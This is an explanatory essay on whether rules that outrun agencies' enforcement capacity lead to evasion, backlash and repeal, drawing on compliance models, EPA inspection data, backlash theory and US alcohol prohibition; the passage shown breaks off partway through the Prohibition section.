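# Do regulatory mandates that outrun enforcement capacity provoke backlash and reversal?

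## What the claim says and how to test it

Governments often adopt rules that their agencies cannot enforce. A legislature can pass a ban, a registration requirement or a reporting duty in a single session, but hiring inspectors, building a database and getting the legal power to inspect firms take years, and sometimes none of this work is funded. A familiar argument in policy debates is that such rules defeat themselves, because people evade them, opponents organise and the government withdraws them. The usual example is American alcohol prohibition, from 1920 to 1933. The same argument now bears on whether developers of artificial intelligence should have to report their computing power, register with an authority or hold a licence.

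A mandate is a binding rule that requires people, firms or lower levels of government to do something. Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, information, legal powers and outside cooperation that an authority has for detecting and penalising violations. The capacity gap is the difference between what a mandate requires an authority to check and what the authority can check. Checking, or verification, means using evidence that someone does not control to find out whether they have complied. An agency that receives a form from every company but cannot tell whether the forms are true has a capacity gap.

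Spelled out, the claim is a causal chain that starts from a mandate with a capacity gap:

1. The people whom the mandate covers evade it, by hiding the activity, misreporting it or restructuring it so that the rule no longer bites.
2. Evasion makes the rule look unfair to those who comply and futile to everyone else.
3. Opponents organise. This is backlash, meaning organised opposition that a policy itself provokes after its announcement or adoption.
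4. The government reverses the mandate, either by repealing it or by putting a clearly weaker one in its place.

Every step can fail. Many people obey rules that nobody checks, and predicting when a stricter rule will produce more evasion takes a formal model of compliance. Evasion can also go unnoticed, or be noticed without bothering anyone. People who can evade a rule cheaply have little reason to campaign against it. An importer who can bribe a customs officer, for example, has less need of a lower tariff than one who has to pay the tariff. Organised opponents also often lose. Even if each step followed from the one before in seven cases out of ten, the whole chain would be completed only about one time in four.

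Reversal is therefore one of several possible outcomes. The government may postpone the mandate, moving the start date but keeping the content. The mandate may go dormant, staying on the books while authorities hardly enforce it. It may also survive while enforcement catches up, because the authority obtains the staff, data or powers it lacked at the start. Dormancy confirms the part of the claim about evasion but contradicts the part about reversal. Postponement is ambiguous until later events show whether the delay was a slow repeal or the time an agency needed to get ready.

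### How common capacity gaps are

Capacity gaps are too common to study as accidents. *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, 2024) compares environmental and social policy in 21 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 1976 to 2018. It measures the burden on administrators using a grid for each sector, with the things a government might act on along one side and the tools it might use along the other. The environmental grid has 50 targets, such as sulphur dioxide in the air or nitrates in surface water, and a dozen types of tool plus a residual category. The burden is the share of these combinations that a country's laws cover. Portugal's laws covered 2 percent of the environmental grid in 1976 and 33 percent in 2018.

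The capacity measure combines indicators of impartial administration, merit-based hiring, tax collection and the quality of official statistics with one indicator specific to each sector. The gap is based on the ratio of burden to capacity. Italy had the largest average gap in both sectors, at 1.97 for environmental and 2.30 for social policy. Norway had the smallest in environmental policy (−1.65) and Denmark in social policy (−1.86). Zero marks the usual relation between burden and capacity in the sample, so an agency at zero may still be unable to do everything the law requires. The index does seem to track real differences. In 36 interviews, Danish officials mostly said that they had the resources for their tasks, while Italian officials described overburdened offices and a "big disconnect" between politicians and the people carrying out the policy. At a gap of around 1, further environmental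 measures had largely stopped having an effect.

The main finding is that the gap is smaller where the ministry that writes policy is also responsible for implementing it and pays for that work, and where the implementing agencies have a say in the drafting. From the lowest to the highest degree of such integration, the expected gap falls from 1.6 to 0.10 in social policy and from 0.10 to −0.40 in environmental policy. The reasoning is that a minister gets credit for a new law at once, while the cost of carrying it out often falls on someone else's budget. In Germany, for example, the states carry out most environmental law and the federal government does not cover their costs. Public debt widens the gap, because indebted governments spend less on administrators but keep adopting policies.

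In the conclusion of *Triage Bureaucracy*, Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) report that the average stock of environmental policies in the six countries they studied grew by 662 percent between 1976 and 2020, while administrative resources stagnated at best. They saw no general breakdown of government as a result. They also stress that a rule is hard to abolish once some group has an interest in keeping it.

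This counts against the strong form of the claim, because the stock of rules could hardly have grown more than sevenfold on flat resources if capacity gaps reliably ended in repeal. However, Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues acknowledge that their count misses changes in the settings of existing policies. If a legislature keeps its limit on sulphur dioxide but doubles the permitted amount, the count stays the same. The data are therefore evidence against mass repeal, but they could miss widespread weakening of existing rules.

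### What overloaded agencies neglect

Agencies that cannot fulfil all their duties favour the tasks that belong to some policies and neglect those that belong to others. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) call this policy triage in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, an earlier chapter of the same book, and grade it by frequency (how often officials make such trade-offs) and intensity (how much they give up). Triage ranges from an office occasionally letting some work slip to an office routinely abandoning whole duties, which then lie dormant.

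Which duties an agency drops depends on what it worries about. An agency that worries about results protects the policies with the largest effect, and one that worries about throughput does the easy tasks before the complicated ones. An agency that fears legal trouble tends to favour older policies, first come, first served, while one that fears politicians favours new policies and whatever is in the news. In this account, how much triage happens depends on whether politicians can shift the blame for failure onto the agency, whether the agency can lobby successfully for more resources, and whether its staff care enough about the policy to make up the shortfall themselves.

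The best causal evidence comes from the United States. Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990, requiring the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to run a trading scheme for sulphur dioxide from power plants. The scheme began in 1995 with large plants in six of the agency's ten regions, and the other regions followed in 2000. The first six regions received no noticeable extra staff. *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2024) used this staggered start to compare federal inspections at 4,338 sites unrelated to the programme. Before 1995, inspections in the two groups of regions moved nearly in parallel. By the programme's third year, the probability of an inspection in the first six regions had fallen by about 22.6 percent relative to the others. On-site visits fell most. Desk reviews rose slightly, but not enough to compensate, and state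 inspectors did not make up the shortfall. The difference disappeared once every region had to run the programme.

The EPA ran the new programme, but the older clean-air rules lost their inspectors. When one mandate strains an agency's capacity, enforcement of a different mandate can therefore weaken, and people are unlikely to trace the consequences back to the new law. Interviews by Kaplaner and colleagues suggest that other agencies set similar priorities. An Italian official put requests from the European Union first, then those from the ministry, then those from the provinces, and left everything else until there was time. A manager at a German water authority said that checks on whether permit holders still followed their permits tended to fall short, and those checks are verification in the strict sense.

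This complicates the claim about backlash, because prominent, contested mandates are the most likely to attract organised opponents. Where officials answer to politicians, they may also be the last mandates an overloaded agency stops enforcing.

### When the load damages the agency

Triage describes an agency whose capacity stays the same while its duties grow. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) argues that the added duties can also destroy the capacity, which it calls premature load bearing. The book compares this to building a rope bridge across a chasm. An archer shoots a thread across, the thread pulls a string, the string pulls a rope, and the rope pulls a steel cable that can carry heavy loads. If a heavy load is sent across on the string, the string breaks and both are lost.

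Within an agency, the damage happens through individual officials. A high tax rate or a complicated tax code gives taxpayers more to gain from a private deal with the collector. When the temptation becomes strong enough, officials start acting for themselves instead of the organisation. The theory predicts that this change will be abrupt, like an army breaking and running. The agency then finds it hard to recover because the habits that held it together are gone.

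Their evidence is suggestive, and two pieces of it bear directly on what happens to mandates. In Kenya and Pakistan, the rate that customs officers collected rose with the official tariff until the tariff reached about 60 percent. Beyond that, raising the tariff only widened the gap between the official and collected rates. Governments later cut their tariffs, partly because in many countries nobody could collect them. A capacity gap can therefore lead to reversal without organised opposition, because governments give up on rates they cannot collect.

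Construction permits showed the opposite pattern. Across 63 countries, the book compares the time a permit should take by law with the time firms said it took. Firms reported an average of 47 days where the legal procedure implied more than 300, and 58 days where it implied fewer than 200. The book interprets this as a sign that rules an agency lacks the capacity to enforce give way to deals, though it grants that other interpretations are possible. The survey covered firms that had recently obtained a permit, so it leaves out those that gave up or built without one. On the book's interpretation, the strict rules became dormant, staying in force on paper while firms bargained their way past them.

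It is unclear how far this applies to richer countries. The book's curves of collapsing capability are hypothetical, and most of its cases come from poor or war-damaged states under pressure from foreign donors. A well-staffed regulator with one duty too many is far from such a collapse. The idea is still relevant to the political half of the chain. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) argue that highly unrealistic expectations undercut the legitimacy of change and the support of key constituencies. This is close to the step from futility to opposition, although people can stop supporting a rule without organising against it.

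### Where backlash comes from

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, offers the leading account of why people do organise. In *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019), he describes backlash as mobilisation against a policy, during or after its enactment, that weakens the policy's supporters and makes the policy less likely to become established. People mobilise because they expect a material loss or think the policy slights their values or standing. He adds that backlash does not always lead to reversal. In *Countermobilization* (2023), a book on American cases, he writes that a policy can provoke backlash by imposing losses, overreaching, or challenging existing arrangements to which people are strongly attached.

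According to SoRelle's (2025) review, *Countermobilization* argues that backlash requires a grievance, the resources to sustain a fight, and a venue for it, and that the American political system offers many such venues. The book includes episodes without backlash, such as the bailout of savings and loan associations.

Weak enforcement is not on the list of triggers. If anything, the theory implies more backlash when a rule is enforced than when it isn't, because losses provoke opposition and an unenforced rule imposes few losses.

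Weak enforcement could still contribute to backlash or repeal, though the possible mechanisms go beyond what Patashnik proposes. When an authority catches few violators, firms that comply bear costs that their rivals avoid, which gives them a grievance that even-handed enforcement would have prevented. An agency short of information may also compensate with intrusive demands or heavy penalties, which people may see as overreach. Weak enforcement may also leave a rule with few defenders. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said that policies last when they build coalitions with a stake in them and lead firms to make investments that are hard to undo. A mandate that firms evade does neither, because nobody has bought the equipment needed to comply and so nobody loses when the law is repealed. Weak enforcement would then make a mandate easy to repeal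 without giving anyone a new reason to oppose it.

SoRelle doubts whether the concept of backlash is precise enough, since a broad definition includes ordinary lobbying by groups that would have to pay. The same doubt applies to the claim about capacity gaps, because an industry that fought a bill before it passed and keeps fighting afterwards is not reacting to how the law was enforced.

### Rival explanations and the evidence that would separate them

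At least three things besides weak enforcement capacity can bring down a mandate. The first is compliance cost, because a rule can be expensive to obey whether or not anyone can check. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik said that policies are likely to get into trouble if they spread their benefits thinly and impose large, concentrated losses in the short run. The second is partisan turnover. Patashnik cited research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that later Congresses are more likely to repeal laws that one party passed alone, and that the risk is greatest in roughly the first decade. The third is a legal defect. A court can strike down a mandate because the agency lacked authority or skipped a required procedure, regardless of how many inspectors it has.

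In practice, these causes occur together. The individual mandate in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, required most people to carry health insurance. According to Patashnik, the public disliked the mandate from the start, the law's visible costs came years before some of its main benefits, and Republicans fought the law in state legislatures and in the courts. The mandate did not survive, but the popular protection for people with pre-existing conditions did. One can describe this outcome and its causes without mentioning enforcement.

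Unenforced mandates that survived for decades show that a gap in enforcement capacity does not always lead to reversal, and enforceable mandates that were reversed show that reversal can happen without such a gap. A gap could still make reversal more likely. To test this, researchers can compare the same rule before and after an agency gained the means to check compliance, or compare neighbouring jurisdictions that enforced it differently, provided that cost and politics were roughly the same.

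Within a single case, the timing of opposition helps test the claim. If opposition peaked before the mandate took effect, nobody had yet evaded it, so at most, people were reacting to the expectation of weak enforcement. The claim also implies that some people who accepted the goal turned against the rule because it did not work. If the repeal coalition consists of those who originally voted against the mandate, partisanship or cost explains the outcome better. Opponents' earlier actions are better evidence than their stated reasons, because calling a rule unenforceable sounds better than objecting to what it costs them.

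Backlash can also cause the capacity gap. Opponents who cannot repeal a law may still be able to cut the agency's budget, deny it data or persuade local officials not to cooperate. Knill and colleagues warn of governments that weaken their own bureaucracies on purpose. So it matters whether the gap existed when the mandate passed or was created afterwards.

Finally, no single case can correct for selection bias. Mandates that were reversed leave a record of campaigns, hearings and repeal votes, and people write books about them. Dormant mandates leave almost no record, and those whose enforcement caught up soon look as if they had never been in doubt. Any list of famous cases will therefore overstate how often a capacity gap ends in reversal.

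## Why a stricter rule can lower compliance

Most economic work on evasion builds on a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. In this model, a firm obeys a rule if obeying costs no more than the expected fine, which is the probability of detection times the size of the fine. Suppose a filter costs $50,000 and the fine for not having one is $200,000. The firm installs the filter if it thinks its chance of getting caught is at least one in four.

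A firm obeys if c ≤ p × F, where c is its cost of compliance, p the probability of detection and F the fine. In the literature survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, Heyes (2000) derives the compliance rate as the share of firms that meet this condition. More inspections or larger fines raise that share or leave it unchanged. A stricter rule raises c but doesn't change p or F, so it can lead some firms to stop obeying. When enforcement capacity falls short, p is low, and the lower it is, the more firms will disobey a strict rule.

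American workplace safety rules in the early 1980s show how low the expected fine can get. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces these rules, carried out fewer than 70,000 inspections a year. Viscusi (1986) calculated in *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* that, at that rate, an enterprise could expect an inspection less than once every two centuries. The average inspection found fewer than two violations, and the average penalty was $57 per violation, so the expected fine was less than 60 cents a year. OSHA inspected larger workplaces more often, and the average worker's workplace could expect a visit every 34 years, but the expected fine was still very low. Viscusi concluded that an employer could do little about safety and wait for the inspector to arrive.

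Employers still had good financial reasons to prevent accidents, but almost none of them came from OSHA. Viscusi put the extra wages that workers received for dangerous jobs at $69 billion and the premiums for workers' compensation insurance at more than $10 billion, compared with about $6 million in OSHA penalties. The deterrence condition therefore predicts how much a rule changes behaviour, since firms may do much of what the rule requires for other reasons.

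Heyes lists several reasons why raising F rarely makes up for a low p. An agency that catches one violator in a hundred could in principle charge each one a hundred times the cost of compliance, but statutes often cap fines, and severe penalties that fall on a few unlucky firms look capricious. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, and some corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets so that there is little to take.

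A firm decides whether to comply based on the probability p it believes it faces, so an authority may gain from hiding its weakness. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that vague requirements can increase compliance because they hide how much the state can enforce. According to *Legal Standards and Incomplete Monitoring* (2022), however, a regulator can often make up for patchy monitoring of a precise rule by adjusting the penalty, but it often can't do this when the requirement is vague, and patchy monitoring then leads to more violations.

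### When the fine is the same for every violation

In 1979, W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser used this kind of model to ask how strict a standard should be if the agency can't fully enforce it. In their model, every violator pays the same lump sum, however far it falls short of the standard. They concluded that in most circumstances an agency short of enforcement resources should set a less strict standard than it would if it could get everyone to comply.

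Suppose a regulator requires every firm to cut some harm, such as emissions, by an amount s, where s = 1 means eliminating it. Cutting by s costs a firm θs², where θ measures how expensive cuts are for that firm and varies evenly across firms from 0 to 1. Doubling the cut therefore quadruples its cost. Any firm that cuts by less than s faces an expected fine of 0.3, regardless of how far short it falls.

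A firm obeys if θs² ≤ 0.3, or equivalently θ ≤ 0.3/s². When s = 0.55, s² is 0.3025 and 0.3/0.3025 is about 0.99, so 99 percent of firms obey. The other 1 percent cut nothing, because a partial cut would cost money without reducing the fine. The average cut is 0.99 × 0.55, or about 0.55.

Now suppose the regulator demands s = 1. Only the 30 percent of firms with θ ≤ 0.3 obey. Each of them cuts by 1 and the rest cut by 0, so the average cut is 0.30. This is little more than half the previous average, even though the regulator's demand has nearly doubled.

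The average cut is largest at the strictest standard that every firm still obeys, which is √0.3, or about 0.548. Up to that point, the average cut rises one for one with the standard. Beyond it, only a share 0.3/s² of firms obey a standard s, so the average cut is s × 0.3/s² = 0.3/s, which shrinks as the standard gets stricter.

This result depends on how quickly costs rise. If a cut of s cost θs instead of θs², the share of firms complying would be 0.3/s, and the average cut would stay at 0.3 however strict the standard became. The result also depends on how many firms are nearly indifferent between complying and risking the fine. If nearly all firms could meet the stricter standard for much less than the expected fine, few would stop complying and the average cut would rise. The example still shows that a flat fine and costs that rise faster than the required cut can be enough to make a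 stricter rule achieve less.

### When the fine grows with the violation

Ten years later, Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that the advice to choose a looser standard depends on how the penalty is structured. Many penalties in American administrative law vary with the violation. After reviewing inspection and penalty policies under the environmental statutes of the time, Jones concluded that agencies should instead make up for insufficient resources by setting stricter standards.

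The same example, with the same firms and costs, shows how this can happen if the expected fine is now 0.3 times the shortfall. A firm that cuts by a when the standard is s expects to pay 0.3 × (s − a). Cutting slightly more saves it 0.3 per unit in expected fines and costs it 2θa per unit, the slope of θa². The firm keeps cutting until the two are equal, at a = 0.15/θ, or until it reaches the standard, whichever comes first.

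Firms with θ below 0.15/s therefore comply in full. They make up a share 0.15/s of all firms and each cuts by s, so together they add 0.15 to the average cut whatever the standard is. The other firms cut by 0.15/θ each. Adding these up over all values of θ from 0.15/s to 1 gives 0.15 × ln(s/0.15), where ln is the natural logarithm. The average cut is the sum of the two parts:

average cut = 0.15 + 0.15 × ln(s/0.15)

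At s = 0.55 this comes to about 0.34, and at s = 1 to about 0.43. The table adds an intermediate standard.

| Required cut | Flat fine: firms complying | Flat fine: average cut | Proportional fine: firms fully complying | Proportional fine: average cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 99% | 0.55 | 27% | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 53% | 0.40 | 20% | 0.39 |
| 1.00 | 30% | 0.30 | 15% | 0.43 |

With the proportional fine, no firm responds to the stricter standard by cutting less. Firms with high costs were already falling short and don't change their cuts, while firms with low costs cut more. An agency might therefore set a standard that it doesn't expect most firms to meet. If it wanted an average cut of 0.34 and could enforce perfectly, it would require 0.34 from everyone. With the weak proportional fine, it has to require 0.55 to get the same average.

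The flat fine does better at the lenient standard because it punishes small violations much more heavily. Heyes calls this the principle of marginal deterrence. The overall level of the penalty affects whether a firm violates a rule, but once the firm decides to violate it, only the extra penalty for going further affects how far it goes.

The share of firms that comply falls under both kinds of fine, so compliance rates alone would make the stricter rule look like a failure even under the proportional fine, where it reduced more harm. Old American data on air pollution show how much compliance rates and harm can differ. Heyes reports an early estimate by the White House Council on Environmental Quality that 65 percent of industrial sources violated their limits, but only 11 percent of the time, and that their excess emissions were 10 percent of what the standards allowed. Official rates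 can also overstate compliance, because agencies usually count a source as compliant until they can show otherwise. In 1979, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

Jones's reply also has a weakness, because firms can fight fines as well as avoid them. Heyes describes a 1989 model by Kambhu in which the fine is proportional to the shortfall, but a firm can spend money on lawyers to reduce the share it pays. A stricter standard increases the fine at stake, so lawyers become a better investment. Once they have reduced the fine, each unit of shortfall costs the firm less, so it complies less.

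Suppose the firm with the highest costs in the example, θ = 1, can pay a lawyer 0.1 to halve the proportional fine. At s = 0.55 the lawyer isn't worth the fee, and the firm cuts by 0.15. At s = 1 the possible fine is large enough to justify hiring the lawyer, and the firm cuts by only 0.075. Kambhu's conclusion that violators always cut less under a stricter standard depends on his particular assumptions, as Heyes notes, but the mechanism is plausible wherever firms can contest penalties. William Reilly, who ran the EPA from 1989 to 1993, said that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court.

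Firms can also spend money on becoming harder to inspect. In another model Heyes describes, from his own earlier work, a firm might add clean sections to a plant so that an inspector who samples at random is less likely to find the illegal outlet. It might also buy the surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance. More frequent inspections make such spending more worthwhile and can sometimes increase pollution. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect because they encourage firms to use equipment that is easier to inspect. The number of visits is therefore a poor measure of how well an agency with a capacity gap can verify compliance.

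### Choosing a rule that firms will obey

A government that knows its limits could account for them when it sets a standard. Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, work out which standard it should choose. In their model, the government sets the standard and the enforcement budget, and firms then decide whether to comply. Firms' limited wealth caps the fine, and a firm caught violating the standard pays the maximum. The government can therefore get firms to comply with a stricter standard only by catching violators more often.

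As a standard gets stricter, the enforcement budget needed to maintain compliance rises at an increasing rate. Each further tightening adds more to compliance costs than the last, so the expected fine must also rise more steeply. Meanwhile, each additional dollar spent on inspection adds less to the chance of detection.

In the earlier example, for every firm to obey s = 1, including the one with θ = 1, the expected flat fine has to rise from 0.3 to 1. If the most a firm can pay is 2, the chance of detection has to rise from 15 to 50 percent. With diminishing returns, that takes more than three times the enforcement budget.

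If enforcement were free, the government would tighten the standard until the benefit of tightening it further equalled the extra cost to firms. Because a stricter standard also requires more inspectors, the government should stop earlier. Immordino and Pagano prove that the best standard is always less strict than the one a government would choose under perfect enforcement. If enforcement has a large fixed cost, such as setting up an agency, a poor country may do best with no standard.

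Corrupt officials lower the best standard further. In the model, an official can threaten to report a firm even if it has complied. The firm could fight the accusation in court, but courts are expensive and sometimes wrong, so it will pay some fraction α of the maximum fine to make the official go away. A firm that really has violated the rule will pay up to the full amount. Compliance therefore saves the firm only the difference, and the condition for obeying becomes:

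cost of compliance ≤ (1 − α) × probability of detection × maximum fine

If α is one half, an expected fine of 0.3 deters only as much as one of 0.15. In the example, the strictest standard that every firm will obey drops from about 0.55 to 0.39. Honest firms are paying bribes, so they gain little from being honest.

In the model, a government that wants bribes for itself makes rules stricter only up to a point. As corruption gets worse, firms struggle to pay both the bribes and the cost of compliance, and the government starts loosening the standard to keep them in business. This only partly fits the common theory, which Immordino and Pagano call the tollbooth view, that corrupt governments write strict rules to collect money from people who need to get past them.

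Immordino and Pagano also compared environmental regulation across countries and found that standards were stricter in richer countries and laxer in more corrupt ones. This fits their model, in which a government adapts its rules to its enforcement capacity, but people in richer countries may simply want a cleaner environment. *Building State Capability* describes governments that cut customs tariffs they couldn't collect, which is closer to the mechanism in the model.

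### When enforcement depends on informants

All the models so far assume that the authority's budget determines the chance of detection. In practice, much detection depends on people reporting violations they know about. A 2014 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips led to the initial detection of 42.2 percent of fraud cases, compared with 16 percent for management reviews and 2.2 percent for law enforcement. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites these figures and explains why people can stop reporting violations of a law.

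In their model, each person chooses how far to take some harmful behaviour, such as the share of sales to hide from the tax authority. People differ in how much they would like to hide, and the law sets an upper limit. Each person is then matched at random with a business partner, and three things matter to them:

- They want to stay close to their own preferred level.
- They want to be close to their partner, because it is awkward to do business with someone whose books don't match yours.
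- They suffer from other people's harmful behaviour, including their partner's.

On its own, the authority detects violations in only a small share of partnerships. Otherwise it relies on one partner to report the other. A reported violator pays a fine and has to come down to the legal limit. A partner who is also breaking the law can't report, because the investigation would expose them too. In the basic model, law-abiding partners always report, because doing so brings the other person's behaviour closer to their own and reduces the harm they suffer.

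The chance of getting caught therefore depends on how many other people obey. If the authority detects 5 percent of violations by itself and 90 percent of people are law-abiding, a violator is caught about 90 percent of the time. If only 30 percent are law-abiding, the figure is about 34 percent, even though the fine and the authority's budget are the same.

Because of this feedback, the same law can produce very different results. Unless the fine is large enough to deter everyone, there are two stable outcomes, one in which everyone obeys and one in which many people don't. Acemoglu and Jackson cite estimates that Greeks evaded 30 percent of taxes in 2011 and the British 7 percent, though they acknowledge that Greece also has a much larger shadow economy, where taxes are harder to collect whatever the norm.

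Tightening the limit makes obeying it a bigger sacrifice, so some people who were barely willing to comply start breaking the law. They can no longer report anyone, which makes breaking the law safer for others and leads more people to do it. The total effect on harmful behaviour is unclear, because those who still obey do less of it while those who have switched do more. A stricter law can also raise compliance if a partner's behaviour is harmful enough that people prefer to obey so that they can still report it. A strict rule against something that badly hurts the people who see it may therefore produce more informants.

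Timing also matters in a second version of the model, where each generation does business with the one before it. Suppose the older traders all hide about half their sales, and the government suddenly lowers the limit to a tenth. The older traders are exempt from the new limit, so they could report newcomers who break it. But a newcomer forced down to a tenth would be a bad match for a partner who hides half, so the older traders don't report violations. The newcomers expect this and ignore the law. Some people in later generations obey, but the society settles into the outcome with the most law-breaking.

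If the government instead lowers the limit in eight steps of five percentage points, each step causes a much smaller mismatch between partners. The loss from a mismatch grows with the square of the distance, so a step one-eighth the size causes one sixty-fourth of the loss. With a loss that small, even a small chance of an official fine is enough to make newcomers obey. The next generation's partners are then already at the lower level, so the next step causes an equally small loss. The government ends up at the same limit as before, with everyone complying. Acemoglu and Jackson prove this for societies where official detection is weak and people care a lot about matching their partners, so it isn't a general case for gradual rules. A firm that can hide its conduct from its partners, or has no reason to match them, would not respond this way.

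Their main historical illustration is duelling. Louis XIII banned it in France in 1626, and both he and Louis XIV executed officers who took part. The 2014 version of Acemoglu and Jackson's paper cites an estimate of 10,000 duels among French officers in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with more than 4,000 deaths. The authorities heard about few duels unless a participant or witness told them, and those people mostly shared the officers' code. This also fits the model, in which few law-abiding people are in a position to report law-breakers who deal mainly with each other, as duellists and smugglers do. As an example of gradual change, Acemoglu and Jackson's summary for the economics site VoxEU describes smoking bans, which began with public places such as restaurants and cinemas and later reached offices. Both examples are consistent with the model but don't test it, since other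 causes may have contributed. Smoking bans, for instance, also spread as people learned more about the health risks.

In one extension of the model, reporting takes some effort, so people don't report small violations, and everyone tolerates a band of illegal behaviour just above the limit. The law is then permanently dormant for minor offences. In a second extension, rewards can offset the effort of reporting. The US tax authority, for example, pays informants up to 30 percent of what it recovers, and one former banker received $104 million.

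In the other extension, which covers several laws at once, an overly strict law against one kind of behaviour turns many people into law-breakers, who then stop reporting violations of other laws. A new mandate can thus weaken enforcement of other laws, much as the acid rain programme did by drawing away inspectors, but hiring more inspectors to enforce the new mandate would not restore those reports. A moderate second law has the opposite effect in the model, because it gives people another reason to obey the first.

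### From non-compliance to repeal

None of these models explains why a government would repeal a rule. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, Jones, and Acemoglu and Jackson predict how many people will break a given rule, and Acemoglu and Jackson leave voting on laws to future research. In Immordino and Pagano's model, a government chooses the rule, but it knows its enforcement capacity from the start and picks a standard that every firm obeys. It would have no reason to change the rule unless its budget, officials or information changed. To explain a reversal, a model needs to account for people learning that a rule doesn't work, as in a model of voters learning about enforcement that economists have applied to American alcohol prohibition.

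In the worked example, with the flat fine and s = 1, a firm never loses more than 0.3, because it can always ignore the rule and risk the fine. The average loss, including both fines and compliance costs, is about 0.26. Under perfect enforcement, the average firm would lose 0.5 and the worst-affected firm would lose 1. Weak enforcement therefore roughly halves opponents' losses, which on Patashnik's account should make backlash milder. But it also reduces the average cut from 1 to 0.30, which leaves supporters with less to defend against repeal, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger.

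OSHA's early history shows that backlash can weaken enforcement while leaving many of the rules in place. The agency's rules drew ridicule, most famously for requiring portable toilets for cowboys, and employers resented them even though the expected fines were tiny. In 1976, Congress barred OSHA from fining employers with fewer than ten non-serious violations. In October 1978, the agency eliminated or modified 928 regulations, although Viscusi notes that many of the changes were only editorial. Penalties then fell sharply under the Reagan administration. Standards from OSHA's first years still made up most of its safety rules in the mid-1980s. Viscusi expected little further reform of them, because no strong constituency was asking for it and employers who had already complied had less reason to seek it.

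## Alcohol prohibition in the United States, 1920–1933

American alcohol prohibition went through every step from evasion to repeal, but scholars disagree about whether the earlier steps caused the repeal.

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which took effect in January 1920, banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. Congress had passed the National Prohibition Act, usually called the Volstead Act, in October 1919 to enforce it. The act treated any drink with at least half a percent of alcohol as intoxicating, so it covered beer and wine as well as spirits.

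Neither the amendment nor the act banned buying a drink or drinking it. People could keep liquor at home for themselves, their families and their guests if they had acquired it legally. Doctors could prescribe it, and businesses with a permit could use industrial alcohol. Households could also make "non-intoxicating" cider and fruit juice. The act didn't define that term and left juries to decide each case, which made the law nearly impossible to enforce against home winemakers.

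These exceptions made compliance harder to verify, because inspectors had to find out what alcohol was for as well as where it was. In 1926, the official in charge of enforcement told a Senate committee that most bootleg liquor came from diverted industrial alcohol.

### Who enforced the ban

The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), known as the Wickersham report, gives the fullest official account of enforcement. In mid-1920, the federal prohibition service had 1,512 enforcement staff. Ten years later it had 2,836, or about one for every 43,000 Americans. Its annual budget rose from $7.1 million in 1921 to $15 million in 1930, about 12 cents per person, and roughly a tenth of that went to narcotics enforcement. The Customs Bureau and the Coast Guard also worked on smuggling, alongside their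 other duties. But in 1926, only 280 patrolmen covered the land borders with Canada and Mexico.

The service also had trouble finding and keeping good people. Politicians treated the jobs as patronage, most agents in 1920 earned $2,000 a year or less, and agents received no training until 1927. That year Congress required staff to qualify under civil service rules, and 59 percent of those examined failed. By mid-1930, the service had made about 18,000 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for bribery, theft, falsifying records and similar offences. The commission noted that these were only the detected cases.

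The few federal agents could not police the country without state and local help. The Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce it, but didn't require the states to use that power. Thirty-three states already had their own prohibition laws when the amendment passed, and 12 more adopted them afterwards.

New York repealed its state prohibition law in May 1923. Selling liquor was still a federal crime, but the state's police and courts no longer had a state ban to enforce, so enforcement fell mainly to federal agents and courts. Police in New York still gave federal agents a good deal of help, but the commission concluded that states without their own laws had no effective enforcement. Montana repealed its law in 1926 and Wisconsin in 1929, and all three repeals reduced the capacity to enforce the federal ban.

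Many states that kept their laws did little to enforce them. In St. Louis, 486 people were convicted in liquor cases in 1926, and only four went to prison. Federal courts were not set up for large numbers of small cases, so they cleared their backlogs by offering light sentences for guilty pleas. In three crowded urban districts, between 4 and 6 percent of federal convictions in the year to June 1930 led to imprisonment, compared with 41 percent nationwide. Organised sellers could treat the penalties as a business expense. In states that also banned buying liquor, customers who reported a seller risked incriminating themselves, as in Acemoglu and Jackson's model of whistle-blowing.

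Even states willing to enforce prohibition struggled to do so. Virginia had its own enforcement agency, which worked closely with federal officials, but arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years. Kansas had banned alcohol for half a century, yet a federal survey still rated enforcement in its second-largest city as bad.

### How much people still drank

Nobody recorded how much illegal alcohol Americans drank. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), inferred it from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, such as cirrhosis deaths and arrests for drunkenness. These tend to rise and fall with drinking, so Miron and Zwiebel used their relationship to recorded consumption in years when alcohol sales were legal to estimate consumption during the ban.

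By this method, alcohol consumption fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then recovered to between 60 and 70 percent over the next several years. It was almost unchanged immediately after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

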